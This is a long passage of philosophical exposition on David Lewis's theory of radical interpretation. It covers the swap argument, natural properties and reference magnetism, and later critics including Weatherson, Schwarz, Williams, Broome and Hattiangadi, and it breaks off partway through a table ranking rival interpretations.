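Once we know the causal roles of an agent's inner states, we still have to say what each state is about. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, begins with principles of fit, which match contents to causal roles. An intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up. If round objects in front of people's eyes usually cause a certain inner state, we have reason to interpret that state as the experience of seeing something round, and it should usually lead to the belief that something round is there.

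Lewis then gives a simplified formal version. Instead of treating each belief separately, he uses a single pair of functions, P and U, for the agent's whole system of beliefs and desires. P represents how the agent would form beliefs in response to any evidence, and U represents its basic values. Suppose the agent has received a body of evidence e. Its credence in any proposition should now be P of that proposition given e, so the formula for expected utility becomes

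EU(a | e) = Σ P(w | a and e) × U(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might be. P and U fit the agent if and only if every possible body of evidence e would put the agent into a state that causes an action with the highest EU(a | e), or one of the highest if there is a tie.

The word "every" makes this much more demanding than the 1974 principle about Karl's behaviour, because it covers evidence the agent never receives. Elliott's example is a man who fears clowns but lives in a town the circus never visits. He never runs from a clown, but part of what makes his state a fear of clowns is that it would make him run if he saw one. An interpreter who considers only the man's actual evidence and behaviour will miss this.

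It also makes it harder to ascribe strange goals to Mary, such as a desire for mud. She would push away a bowl of mud if a waiter set one in front of her, and complain if her soup had grit in it. The same U has to make sense of all these responses, with credences that change only as the evidence changes.

### Karl and others of his kind

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that his original statement of the problem had been too individualistic. If we looked only at Karl, any peculiarity in how his brain worked would alter what his states were about. Lewis illustrates the problem with a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain electronic state in this model is the state of having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of that model. Suppose one 58C leaves the factory with a fault,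 so that it can still be in that state but the state no longer has its usual effects. If we studied only the faulty calculator, we would have no reason to connect the state with that number. Lewis says we would still be right to say that the number is in register 17.

Lewis thinks people are similar. Karl might want fame because he is in the state that typically plays the role of wanting fame in humans, even if it makes him hide from photographers. Someone who studied only Karl might never guess that he wants fame. To interpret him, we therefore need a scheme that assigns beliefs and desires to physical states throughout his kind. The scheme should do best overall across people and times, including how these people might have been in other circumstances. Karl has whatever attitudes the best scheme assigns to the states he is in.

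On Lewis's later view, the best interpretation of Karl considered alone can be wrong about him, which separates Lewis from Davidson's interpretivism. Charity therefore applies less directly to individuals. It favours schemes that make human beings in general fairly sensible, and such a scheme may still imply that Karl is not.

Lewis admits that this has a drawback. It seems that what Karl wants should depend only on Karl, not on what causes what in other people's heads. But it also seems that a mental state can occasionally fail to do what it normally does. Someone who is completely paralysed may still want a drink. Lewis concluded that no theory of roughly his kind could fully respect both intuitions, and he aimed for a compromise. Karl's desire is a state inside Karl, but what makes it a desire for fame depends partly on other people. This dependence is limited because exceptions have to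 be rare.

The compromise works best when it is clear what kind an individual belongs to. The calculator's model number identifies its kind, but Karl belongs to many kinds, some broader than others, and it may be unclear which to use. If different choices of kind would give Karl conflicting desires, Lewis accepts that it is indeterminate what Karl wants. If Karl were the only one of his kind, the interpreter would have to rely on Karl's own states, as he is and as he might have been.

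### The swap argument

In 1974 Lewis said that if anyone proved that two very different interpretations could perfectly satisfy all his constraints, this would show only that he had not yet found every constraint. By 1983 he had a proof that two very different interpretations could perfectly satisfy the principle of fit, at least in his simplified model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before lunch Mary has a credence of 0.5 that she will order mushroom soup and then see, smell and taste exactly what someone eating it would. The soup may be ordinary, or it may become a kangaroo whenever nobody is observing it. For simplicity, treat each possibility as a single world. Mary receives all the same evidence and does all the same things in both worlds. Lewis calls such worlds equivalent and groups them into classes.

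On the sensible interpretation, the world with ordinary soup has a credence of 0.49 and a utility of 10. The world with the kangaroo has a credence of 0.01 and a utility of −10, since she would hate to have a kangaroo in her bowl. If she orders, she will be in one of these two worlds, so the expected utility of ordering is

(0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10)) / 0.5 = 4.8 / 0.5 = 9.6

If she orders nothing, she gets 0, so she orders the soup. Now let the two worlds exchange both their numbers. Ordinary soup has a credence of 0.01 and a utility of −10, and the kangaroo has a credence of 0.49 and a utility of 10. The expected utility of ordering is

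(0.01 × (−10) + 0.49 × 10) / 0.5 = 4.8 / 0.5 = 9.6

Mary still orders the soup, but on this interpretation she is 98 per cent confident that what she orders will turn into a kangaroo, and she hopes it will.

More evidence can't help, because of how Lewis defines the classes. Any body of evidence that Mary might have is either present in both worlds or absent from both, and the same is true of any action. So whenever she learns something, either both worlds remain possible or neither does. If both remain, their credences rise or fall in the same proportion. For any action and any evidence, we can therefore calculate expected utility without looking inside the classes:

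EU(a | e) = Σ P(K | a and e) × V(K)

Here K ranges over the classes, P(K | a and e) is Mary's credence in a whole class, and V(K) is the average utility within it, weighted by credence. The swap kept the class's total credence at 0.5 and its average utility at 9.6, and it changed no other class. Every action therefore has the same expected utility as before, whatever the evidence. Fit depends only on which actions have the highest expected utility given each piece of evidence, so the two interpretations fit equally well.

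This includes what Mary would have done if things had gone differently. If the waiter had brought mud, she would have been in a world from another class, whose numbers the swap didn't change. A world where she ever heard the kangaroo knock over a chair would also belong to another class, because her evidence would be different.

An exact swap isn't necessary either. Any numbers will work if they keep the class's total credence at 0.5 and its average utility at 9.6, as the four sets below do.

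| Interpretation of Mary | Credence in ordinary soup | Utility of ordinary soup | Credence in kangaroo | Utility of kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| Swapped | 0.01 | −10 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Strange desire only | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 | 480 |
| Strange belief only | 0.01 | 9.6 | 0.49 | 9.6 |

If Mary's desire alone is strange, she is almost sure that she will get ordinary soup, which she doesn't care about, and orders it for the 2 per cent chance of a kangaroo. If her belief alone is strange, she expects a kangaroo and would be just as happy with soup. So correcting her beliefs wouldn't be enough to correct her desires, or vice versa.

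The kangaroo is a mild example. Lewis points out that any decent world is equivalent to one where everything the agent never observes is horrible, and also to worlds where the unobserved parts break every pattern found in the observed ones. With suitable changes, an interpreter can therefore represent a kind and sensible man as hoping that unseen people are in agony. The new interpretation matches the old one on every action he would ever take, including how often he gives to charity, but differs on whether he has what he wants.

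Lewis calls the simplifications in his model dire. It omits intentions, changes in basic values, the limits of people's logical abilities, beliefs about oneself and the way reasons cause actions. He conjectures that an interpreter could still construct perverse interpretations if the model included all of these, but he doesn't prove it. His argument establishes that fit, as he defines it, never determines what an agent thinks about matters that make no difference to its evidence or behaviour. Whether the same is true of actual human psychology depends on whether the conjecture is correct.

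### Presumptions of humanity

Lewis needs constraints that are not about causal roles to exclude these interpretations, so he adds principles of humanity, a term he takes from Grandy. Like Grandy's principle, they favour attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. They apply mainly to the agent's basic values and its dispositions to form beliefs.

*Reduction of Mind* includes presumptions against three sorts of oddity. The first is against odd basic desires. Lewis says that a basic desire for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, although someone might want mud for a reason, such as a skin treatment. The second is against odd inductive biases, the tendencies that make some hypotheses more credible than others before there is any evidence. The third is against ineligible contents. Eligibility is how well suited something is to be thought about, and Lewis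 ties it to naturalness, so gerrymandered contents are less eligible than contents that involve real resemblances.

These presumptions overlap, as a few examples show. All but the one about the sunrise come from Lewis.

| Ascription | Bizarre basic desire | Bizarre inductive bias | Gerrymandered content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a saucer of mud for its own sake | Yes | No | No |
| Takes each sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow | No | Yes | No |
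| Expects unexamined emeralds to be grue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wants a long life, unless born on a Monday, and in that case a life of an even number of weeks | Yes | No | Yes |

Eligibility doesn't help with mud or the sunrise, because neither is an arbitrary grouping. In the grue and long-life examples, the presumptions about biases and basic desires already apply, but eligibility also explains why these particular biases and desires are bizarre. An interpreter told only to ascribe sensible expectations must rely on her own sense that green is a sensible thing to expect and grue isn't. Davidson's interpreter was in this position, with only human judgements of similarity to go by. Lewis thinks that green things resemble one another whether or not anybody notices, and that this is part of why green is the better content to ascribe.

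This still allows gerrymandered propositions, because P gives a credence to every set of worlds, however odd. Even on the sensible interpretation, Mary has a credence of 0.01 in the kangaroo. So in a model with only P and U, eligibility must affect which P and U we choose. P should make it likely that fairly natural properties follow regular patterns, and U should depend on fairly natural features of the world. The interpreter can therefore use eligibility to compare biases and desires, alongside her other ideas of what is reasonable.

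On the swapped interpretation, Mary strongly expects soup to change its nature whenever nobody is observing it, and has a basic desire that it should. The sensible interpretation fits her behaviour equally well without ascribing either attitude to her, so Lewis's theory favours it. Elliott regards naturalness as an inessential part of the theory, and the presumptions about biases and basic desires may be enough to reach this result.

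### Adding and quadding

Eligibility matters most clearly for intentions, which P and U leave out. Lewis discusses a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Quadding gives the same answer as adding when the numbers are small, but gives 5 whenever any of them exceeds some very large bound. The puzzle is why a schoolgirl who has done many sums, none of them near the bound, intends to add rather than to quadd.

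Her past answers fit both intentions, and so does anything she tells herself about the rule, since an interpreter can reinterpret those words too. What she would do with numbers above the bound might not distinguish the two intentions either. Lewis notes that she might act on neither, and instead put her homework away and complain that the problems were too hard.

Lewis accepts the naive answer that the girl intends to add. Adding means carrying on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding means doing something different, and nothing in her head amounts to an intention to change her method at a certain point. This answer requires a sense in which all cases of adding are alike and cases of quadding are not. If every grouping were as good as every other, "the same way" would apply to quadding just as well. Lewis says that adding is far from perfectly natural, but that quadding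 is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition joins two different procedures with an "or".

The presumption can be overridden. Suppose the girl grows up, understands the puzzle, and resolves to start quadding tomorrow to tease philosophers. The causes and effects of her state are now a worse fit for an intention to add, and this can outweigh the greater naturalness of adding. On this view, without such evidence for quadding, we interpret her as intending to add, and we needn't find a special fact in her head that makes her an adder.

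### Part of what content is

Lewis claims that the problem of interpretation would have no solution without the presumption in favour of natural properties, so he is not offering it merely as a rule of thumb for guessing what people think about. He also holds that the distinction between natural and unnatural properties has to come first and then helps to determine what anyone is thinking, so properties do not become natural because we take an interest in them.

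He compares content with laws of nature. On his account, a regularity is a law if it belongs to the best overall system for describing the world. A system is good partly because it uses natural properties, so laws tend to involve them. Similarly, Mary wants whatever the best scheme of interpretation assigns to her state, and assigning natural contents makes a scheme better.

Elliott explains the status of these principles by comparing contents to temperature readings, as Lewis did in his letters. On this view, contents are labels we give inner states to keep track of what they do, and the principles of humanity narrow the choice of labels much as fixing a unit and a zero point narrows the choice of temperature scale. This comparison has the same problem as Davidson's, because rival interpretations can differ on whether Mary got what she wanted. To explain how the principles could settle whether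 she did, Lewis relies on his claim that scoring well, including on naturalness, is part of what it is to be the content of a desire.

Lewis defends this claim largely on the grounds that he knows of no alternative. He says we have no idea how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally eligible. This would be a strong argument if fit were the only other constraint. But he has also introduced presumptions about basic desires and inductive biases, and his argument against relying on fit doesn't show that these would be insufficient without naturalness.

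### Eligible words and eligible thoughts

Lewis applies eligibility to words as well as to attitudes. Philosophers use the term "reference magnetism" for the general idea that when several candidates fit the use of a word or thought equally well, the word or thought is about the most natural one. Someone could accept this idea for words and reject it for thoughts, or the reverse.

Applied to words, Lewis's constraint makes some things better candidates than others for what a name or predicate refers to. Lewis gives the example of a cat called Bruce, who is always followed, a few steps behind, by a cat-shaped region of air, dust and carpet whose matter changes as it moves. Bruce is much the better candidate for a name to refer to, because he has a boundary where density and chemical composition change abruptly and the region does not. Lewis introduced this constraint in reply to the American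 philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that almost any consistent theory could come out true if we were free to choose what its words refer to.

When we interpret words, we weigh eligibility against how well an interpretation makes speakers' theories come out true. *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker, 2004) calls this approach global descriptivism. We interpret all of a person's vocabulary at once, looking for the assignment of things and properties that comes closest to making their whole theory true, and we exclude assignments that are too gerrymandered. When we interpret attitudes, we instead weigh eligibility against the causal roles of inner states. Here the naturalness requirement applies to the content of a belief or desire, which Lewis treats as a property that the agent takes itself to have or wants to have, such as being a person who is about to eat soup.

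A person can have a word for a gerrymandered property without any tendency to expect or want things to have it. For example, a lecturer explaining Goodman's puzzle refers to grue when she uses the word "grue", because she has defined the word and nothing more natural fits the definition. Yet she expects the next emerald to be green, like everyone else.

Lewis would have preferred to begin with attitudes and derive the meanings of words from them, but he discussed words first because Putnam had. Stalnaker agrees that Putnam's problem would arise for attitudes too, but doubts that the same remedy would work. In a language, we can require each predicate to stand for a natural property. But Lewis denies that everyday psychology commits us to predicates in the head. He assigns content to a person's entire system of beliefs and desires, which may or may not divide into smaller pieces. If it does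 not, it has no pieces to match one by one with natural properties.

Lewis can reply that eligibility applies to the properties people believe or want themselves to have, whether or not anything in their heads resembles a word. But these properties are never very natural. Being about to eat mushroom soup is far less natural than having a certain mass or charge, which are Lewis's examples of fundamental properties. In *Reduction of Mind* he says only that the properties people believe or want themselves to have must not be too far from fundamental. To apply that test to Mary, an interpreter must be able to say that being about to eat kangaroo soup is further from fundamental than being about to eat ordinary soup, and how much weight to give that difference relative to everything else that makes a desire reasonable.

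## The view that reasonableness, not naturalness, rules out strange goals

Schwarz thinks that an interpreter would lose very little if she stopped asking how far kangaroo soup is from fundamental physics but kept the rest of Lewis's theory. She would still look for beliefs and desires that fit the causal roles of Mary's inner states, and would still presume that Mary has no bizarre basic desires or inductive biases.

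An interpreter needs some presumption about what people want in any case, because naturalness won't rule out a craving for mud. But a desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo is even more unusual than a desire for mud. A presumption strong enough to exclude the mud should exclude the kangaroo too, so the interpreter doesn't need naturalness to exclude it. Similarly, someone could hold wild beliefs about human history that involve no gerrymandered properties, such as that Napoleon conquered Japan. Whatever stops an interpreter from ascribing those beliefs without good evidence should also stop her from ascribing a belief in soup that turns into a kangaroo.

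Schwarz suggests treating these presumptions as separate commonplaces of everyday psychology, such as that people have no basic desire for mud and don't believe that soup changes into an animal when nobody is observing it. Lewis derived the commonplaces about gerrymandered contents from a general principle in favour of natural properties, but Schwarz isn't convinced that anyone needs the principle. He also finds it odd that the principle would make physicists the final authorities on what Mary wants, since Lewis left it to them to discover which properties are fundamental. Schwarz doubts that everyday psychology gives physicists that role. This may matter little in practice, because it is hard to imagine a discovery in physics that would make kangaroo soup more natural than ordinary soup.

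A different weakness of a list of commonplaces is that it could never be complete. An interpreter can immediately reject the idea that people want soup that turns into a heron on Thursdays, even though nobody has ever considered it. She evidently recognises something that the bizarre desires have in common. Lewis could say that these desires are all gerrymandered. Anyone who wants to do without naturalness has to say what else makes a belief or desire unreasonable, and the obvious place to look is a general theory of rationality.

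### Rational belief

Weatherson applies this idea to emeralds in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. The jeweller has seen many emeralds, all of them both green and grue. Her evidence makes it rational to believe that all emeralds are green, but she would need more evidence to rationally believe that they are all grue. Charity, as Lewis understands it, requires an interpreter not to ascribe irrational beliefs without need, so the interpreter should ascribe to her the belief that they are all green. On this account, naturalness affects what the jeweller thinks only by affecting what it is rational for her to think.

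Weatherson argues that "naturalness" covers two things. A property is natural in a metaphysical sense if it makes for real resemblance and appears in the basic laws of nature. It is natural in an epistemic sense if people can reasonably expect it to carry over from observed cases to unobserved ones without prior evidence that it does. Lewis didn't separate the two senses, but they can apply to different properties. People easily generalise about colours, which play no central part in the laws of nature. Being an electron is about as fundamental as a property can be, yet Weatherson doubts that anyone could reasonably generalise from one electron to the next without knowing that it is fundamental.

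His further argument uses Lewis's view that the content of a belief is a property the believer takes herself to have. The jeweller might take herself to live in a world where all emeralds are green, or in one where all emeralds are grue. Everything else in her world, including teapots and clouds, also has the property of living in a world of that kind, so neither property makes the things that have it resemble one another. Neither appears in a law of nature either. The two contents therefore seem about equally unnatural in the metaphysical sense, although her evidence supports one much better than the other.

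A defender of Lewis could reply that the two contents differ because one involves green and the other involves grue, but the properties a content involves are an unreliable guide to whether it is reasonable to believe. Davidson's invented words "emerose" and "gred", which group some emeralds with roses and some green things with red ones, both pick out gerrymandered properties. Yet Weatherson points out that it doesn't take much evidence to believe rationally that all emeroses are gred.

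Weatherson also thinks that everyone needs epistemic naturalness in some form. If the emeralds the jeweller has seen gave equal support to every generalisation that fits them, they would support the claim that all emeralds are green if she has observed them and purple if she hasn't. They would give the same support to versions of that claim with blue, red or any other colour in place of purple, so she could never learn anything from them about the next emerald. Weatherson leaves open what makes a property natural in this sense. It might belong to a cluster of features that tend to occur together in nature, or just be one that human beings in fact generalise about.

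Elliott limits the role of naturalness in another way. On his reading of Lewis, an interpreter first looks for interpretations that fit the causal roles of Mary's inner states, then uses the principles of humanity mainly to choose among those that fit equally well. Naturalness is one of several considerations at this second stage, so it can help to explain why Mary doesn't want kangaroo soup, even though wanting it would fit everything she would ever do. But it can't make her want soup if her behaviour shows that she wants salad.

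### What Lewis himself held

Lewis's readers disagree about how much of this was his own view. On what Weatherson calls the orthodox interpretation, a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. He finds this reading in the work of Theodore Sider, Stalnaker and Robert Williams, and in one of his own early papers. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007), Williams argued that such a theory has absurd results, because ordinary sentences could be truths about very natural parts of a mathematical model. Weatherson replies that Lewis's actual theory avoids these results. When O'Leary says that the beer is in the fridge, Daniels walks to the fridge. We can make sense of the walk by ascribing to Daniels a new belief about beer, but not one about a mathematical model.

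According to Schwarz, Lewis defended the orthodox theory in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) only as a good answer on Putnam's own terms. Elsewhere Lewis derives the meanings of sentences from conventions, which depend on what people believe and expect of one another. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride reply that the two accounts complement each other, since conventions settle when whole sentences are true and naturalness settles what individual words refer to. They also cite Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which he says that fairly determinate content requires reference magnetism.

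Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, answers that the letters fit his reading too. He accepts that Lewis thought naturalness affects attitudes and, through them, words. He also cites a 1993 footnote, which he considers stronger evidence against his reading, where Lewis says that a thing's own nature can make it a better candidate for being referred to or thought about. The dispute is therefore mainly about the meaning of words, since neither side denies that Lewis gave naturalness some role in determining what people believe and want. Lewis's letters can't show whether he needed to give it that role.

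### Karl's bubble

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, shows how much reasonableness or naturalness must still rule out. He develops Lewis's swap argument, in which very different interpretations fit an agent equally well, into what he calls the bubble puzzle. In the puzzle, Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. The ordinary explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes that hitting it will make him rich.

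Karl's bubble is the part of the world that determines what evidence he receives and what he does. Suppose it extends a few hundred miles around him. For any ordinary world that Karl might live in, we can describe a second world that is identical inside the bubble and empty outside it. Karl sees, hears and does the same things in both.

Under the formula for expected utility that Lewis used in his swap argument, Karl's choices depend only on his credence in each group of such matching worlds and on the average utility within the group. An interpreter can therefore distribute his credence within a group however she likes. She can move it all to the empty twin, so that Karl is certain there is nothing beyond the hills, or divide it evenly between the two worlds. She can also leave the division undefined, so that Karl has no views about anything beyond his surroundings.

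On this last interpretation, Karl has a credence that he will catch the money and a utility for catching it, but no opinion about whether Australia exists. If he has a cousin there, he may want to hear her cheerful voice on the telephone, but he has no wish for her to be happy, even though he makes every choice that an affectionate cousin would make.

It isn't clear that naturalness excludes this interpretation. Karl has no grue-like beliefs about distant places, because the interpretation gives him no beliefs about them at all. Someone who relies on naturalness could reply that the edge of the bubble is an arbitrary boundary, like the edge of the region of air that follows Bruce the cat. An appeal to reasonableness is more direct, because Karl has seen maps, ships and letters with foreign stamps, and someone with that evidence ought to believe in distant places.

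The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence. If Karl can see the stars themselves, his bubble includes them. If he is directly aware only of his own sensations, it shrinks to his own mind, and an interpreter could interpret him as having no views even about the seesaw. Williams compares this with the position of George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher who held that only minds and their ideas exist. Berkeley could accept the narrowest bubble and say that Karl misses nothing, because there is nothing outside it to have views about.

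Williams shows that the puzzle survives if Karl's evidence makes him more confident of things without making him certain. A change in how Karl makes decisions has a bigger effect. The formula so far measures how good the news would be if Karl learned that he was going to hit the seesaw. Lewis himself preferred causal decision theory, which measures what hitting it would bring about. To do this, it holds fixed Karl's credences about background facts that he can't affect, such as whether there is anything outside the bubble:

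Score(a) = Σ P(B) × V(a and B)

Here B ranges over the possible backgrounds, P(B) is Karl's credence in each, and V(a and B) is the average utility of doing a given B. The numbers in the table are invented. They assume that Karl is as likely to hit the seesaw as not, and that he would hate to be rich with nowhere to spend the money. The first four rows give a credence followed by a utility. Leaving the seesaw alone always has a utility of 0.

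| | Ordinary interpretation | One pair exchanged | Both pairs exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits it, ordinary world | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −20 | 0.01, −20 |
| Hits it, empty outside | 0.01, −20 | 0.49, 10 | 0.49, 10 |
| Leaves it, ordinary world | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, 0 |
| Leaves it, empty outside | 0.01, 0 | 0.01, 0 | 0.49, 0 |
| Score for hitting it, earlier formula | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Score for hitting it, causal formula | 9.4 | −5 | 9.4 |

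When the interpreter swaps only the numbers for hitting the seesaw, Karl's credence that the world outside the bubble is empty rises from 0.02 to 0.5. On the causal formula he should then leave the seesaw alone, so this interpretation no longer explains why he hits it. But she can avoid this problem by swapping the two backgrounds completely. Karl's credence that the world outside is empty is then 0.98, and all his choices are the same as before.

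The interpretation on which Karl has no views about whether there is anything beyond his surroundings does worse, because the causal formula requires a credence for each background. So if he follows causal decision theory, he must have some opinion on this, but his behaviour doesn't determine what it is.

### Reasons as the missing constraint

Williams left the solution open in 2016 but offers one in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), as part of a theory that builds up content in three stages. Perceptions and intentions come first and get their content from their functions. A thermostat, for example, contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The bending represents the temperature because the thermostat works properly only if each degree of bending goes with a particular range of temperatures. Williams thinks perceptions represent things in roughly the same way. Language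 comes last, and words get their meanings from conventions among people who already have beliefs and desires.

Beliefs and desires come between perception and action, and a simple appeal to function doesn't work for them. Sally may believe on good evidence that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow. If it falls down, her belief is false, although nothing in her has malfunctioned. Williams proposes that the correct interpretation of beliefs and desires is the one that makes the agent most rational. Elliott thinks people wrongly attribute this view to Lewis, who expected ordinary agents to be only moderately rational.

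Williams means more by "rational" than consistent. A man who thought there was nothing beyond the hills could have consistent credences and always act correctly on them, but he would not believe what his evidence supports. Williams therefore adds further basic facts to the physical ones, about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action. An interpreter can use these facts to reject the bubble interpretations, because those interpretations make Karl less reasonable than the ordinary one does.

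Rules about belief cannot exclude every strange desire. The last section described an interpretation on which Mary is almost sure that she will get ordinary soup but orders it for the small chance of a kangaroo. Her beliefs are sensible, and her order makes sense given what she wants. To exclude this interpretation, an interpreter must also consider what Mary has reason to pursue. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, describes the correct interpretation as the most "reason-responsive" one. If Mary has reason to want a meal and no reason to want a kangaroo in her bowl, the ordinary interpretation makes her more responsive to reasons.

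Naturalness still matters because of the rules about belief. Suppose Sally notices that red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all of them do. We could reinterpret her idea of red as picking out some arbitrary grouping that includes the same balls. Williams replies that arbitrary groupings are no use in explanations, so this reinterpretation would make her worse at forming beliefs from what she sees. He thus derives a preference for natural contents from a theory of good reasoning and doesn't have to add it as a further rule.

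Imogen Dickie tested this with a case in which colours explain nothing, because the red balls turn upwards only when a demon hits them with a tennis racquet on a whim. Williams answers that Sally's conclusion is still a good explanation of what she has seen, though a false one, and that she is justified in believing it. To defend this, he treats fitness for explanation as a feature that a property has regardless of what happens in the world, and he gives naturalness as an example of such a feature. His theory may therefore still need something like Lewis's natural properties, but as part of an account of justified belief.

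Reasons may also explain some of what people have used naturalness to explain. Many philosophers think that people with very different moral opinions still mean the same thing by "wrong". In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams explains this shared meaning by combining his theory of interpretation with assumptions about ethics itself, and he distinguishes his explanation from reference magnetism.

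### Maurice's holiday

A similar question arises in utility theory when we decide what to count as an outcome. John Broome's *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) gives the example of Maurice. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and he would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. If the only outcomes are home, Rome and the mountains, no utility function can represent these preferences, since Rome would need a higher number than the mountains, the mountains a higher number than home, and home a higher number than Rome.

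Maurice can reply that staying at home is two different outcomes. It is restful if he has turned down Rome, but cowardly if he has turned down the mountains. We can then give each outcome a number that matches his choices.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

The same method removes any cycle. The woman who paid to swap her apple for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again can say that getting an apple back is a different outcome from keeping the one she had. If an interpreter may always divide outcomes like this, everyone has consistent preferences, whatever they choose.

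Broome therefore allows an interpreter to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to care about being a coward, then Maurice is consistent. But under Broome's rule, he could not remove a cycle in his preferences by distinguishing trips to Rome with odd ticket numbers from trips with even ones, because it is not rational to care about ticket numbers.

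Naturalness would be a poor substitute for this rule. Electric charge is one of Lewis's examples of a fundamental property, but Maurice normally has no reason to prefer one charge on his suitcase to another. Cowardice is a far less natural property, yet it may matter a great deal to him.

Broome was arguing against a view that philosophers associate with David Hume, that preferences only have to be consistent to be rational. If Broome is right, requiring consistency excludes nothing until we say which differences it is irrational to care about. A follower of Hume could answer that we should divide an outcome whenever the person really cares about the difference, however silly. But an interpreter is trying to find out what Maurice cares about, and she can't offer him a direct choice between his two ways of staying at home. At some point she has to rely on her view of what it makes sense to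 care about.

### Whether reasons are any less contentious

Lewis's theory requires some groupings to be objectively better than others, and Williams's requires some beliefs and desires to be objectively more reasonable than others. Many people will find Williams's requirement at least as hard to accept, because reasons seem even further removed from Karl's particles than resemblances between things do. An interpreter could know every physical fact about Karl and still wonder what he has reason to want.

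The view needs fairly few extra assumptions about belief, since anyone who thinks that people learn from experience already accepts that the jeweller's evidence supports some expectations better than others. Williams is also attracted to an account by the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, on which a justified belief comes from a properly functioning system whose purpose is to produce true beliefs, and which does so reliably in normal circumstances. If evolution can give a system this purpose, facts about justification may depend partly on natural history.

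Williams accepts a surprising consequence of this. If an exact duplicate of Sally formed by chance and had an experience just like Sally's when she sees a tomato, the experience would give the duplicate no reason to believe that something round was there. Davidson similarly claimed that the replica of himself in the swamp had no thoughts.

The problem is worse for desire. People who agree about emeralds may disagree about courage, and therefore about whether Maurice is consistent. Interpreters can often ignore such disputes, since hardly anyone would defend a basic desire for mud. But if two interpretations fit Maurice equally well and differ over a disputed value, on this view what he wants depends on who is right about that value.

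The appeal to reasonableness might also be circular. In 1974 Lewis compared Karl's basic values with ours. If Karl counts as wanting soup partly because this makes him similar to us, we can't then explain our own desire for soup by our similarity to people like Karl. Schwarz holds that a theory that explains content in other terms shouldn't refer to the contents of our own states, which is one reason he prefers separate commonplaces. "People have no basic desire for mud" is about mud and people in general, and doesn't mention what we want. Our own tastes may explain why we find it obvious, but they aren't part of the definition.

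Williams avoids the circle by treating facts about reasons as basic, although an interpreter still has to use her own judgement to decide what they are. The risk of circularity is greater if naturalness itself depends on us. Weatherson allows that epistemic naturalness may depend on how human beings generalise, and Schwarz thinks that Lewis was too quick to reject subjective kinds of naturalness as circular. Whether Schwarz is right depends on whether we can describe how people generalise without first saying what they believe.

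### Agents with strange values

A theory that made it impossible to want mud would be too strict, because somebody might want it. Suppose a man refuses soup, digs up mud, keeps it in a saucer beside his bed and continues after learning that it won't help his skin. To explain this by ordinary desires, an interpreter would have to ascribe stranger and stranger beliefs to him. Lewis's presumptions can give way here. If Elliott is right that they mainly decide between interpretations that fit equally well, the interpretation that fits better is correct, and the man wants mud. Williams can agree, since even the most rational interpretation may leave the man with an unreasonable desire. But Williams has to compare that desire with the unreasonable beliefs that could replace it, and it isn't obvious how to do so.

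Williams admits that his approach would be harder to apply to aliens. We would need an account of alien rationality, or a theory of rationality that made no assumptions about human beings, and we have neither. The problem is worse if a creature, or a machine with goals that nobody intended, has basic values that make no sense by human standards.

Suppose an alien spends every day stacking wet leaves in fours, with no further purpose that anyone can discover. We could interpret it as wanting leaves to be in fours everywhere, or as wanting them in fours wherever it could ever observe or affect them and in fives everywhere else. Both interpretations fit everything it would ever do. Neither desire is reasonable by human standards, so a presumption that only excludes unreasonable desires doesn't help us choose between them.

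Someone who relies on reasonableness could say that the desire for fives elsewhere is worse, because the change is arbitrary and a rational agent treats like cases alike. But this assumes that a stack of four here is like a stack of four elsewhere. If we invented a word for stacks of four within the visitor's reach and stacks of five beyond it, the visitor who wants both could claim to want the same thing everywhere. Lewis could answer that the invented word picks out a less natural property. Without naturalness, we need some other reason to count the fours as alike. That humans find them similar isn't enough, because the visitor may not.

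## Whether the constraints single out one interpretation

An interpreter who accepts naturalness as well as reasonableness can rule out more strange interpretations, but she also has more constraints that can conflict. Lewis said in 1974 that if no interpretation satisfied all his principles perfectly, the correct one would be the best compromise between them. He didn't say how to find that compromise, and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that there may be no acceptable way to do it.

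### An election between interpretations

Suppose Ruth touches the iron gate outside her house on weekday mornings but not at weekends. Here are three interpretations of her:

- A: She wants to make sure that the gate is shut.
- B: She wants, for its own sake, to touch the gate on working days and not on other days.
- C: She believes that her work shoes fill her body with a dangerous electric charge, and that touching iron removes it.

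A is the most charitable interpretation. B gives her an odd but harmless desire, and C gives her an alarming belief for which she has no evidence. B fits her behaviour best, because it accounts for everything she does. C accounts for most of it, but not for the Saturdays when she wears the same shoes and ignores the gate. A accounts for the least, because a gate can be open on a Saturday too. C is the most natural interpretation, because charge is a fundamental property, and B is the least natural, because the desire it gives her changes with the calendar.

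Elliott describes how Hattiangadi treats charity, rationalisation and naturalness as three voters who rank the candidates.

| Constraint | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | A | B | C |
| Rationalisation | B | C | A |
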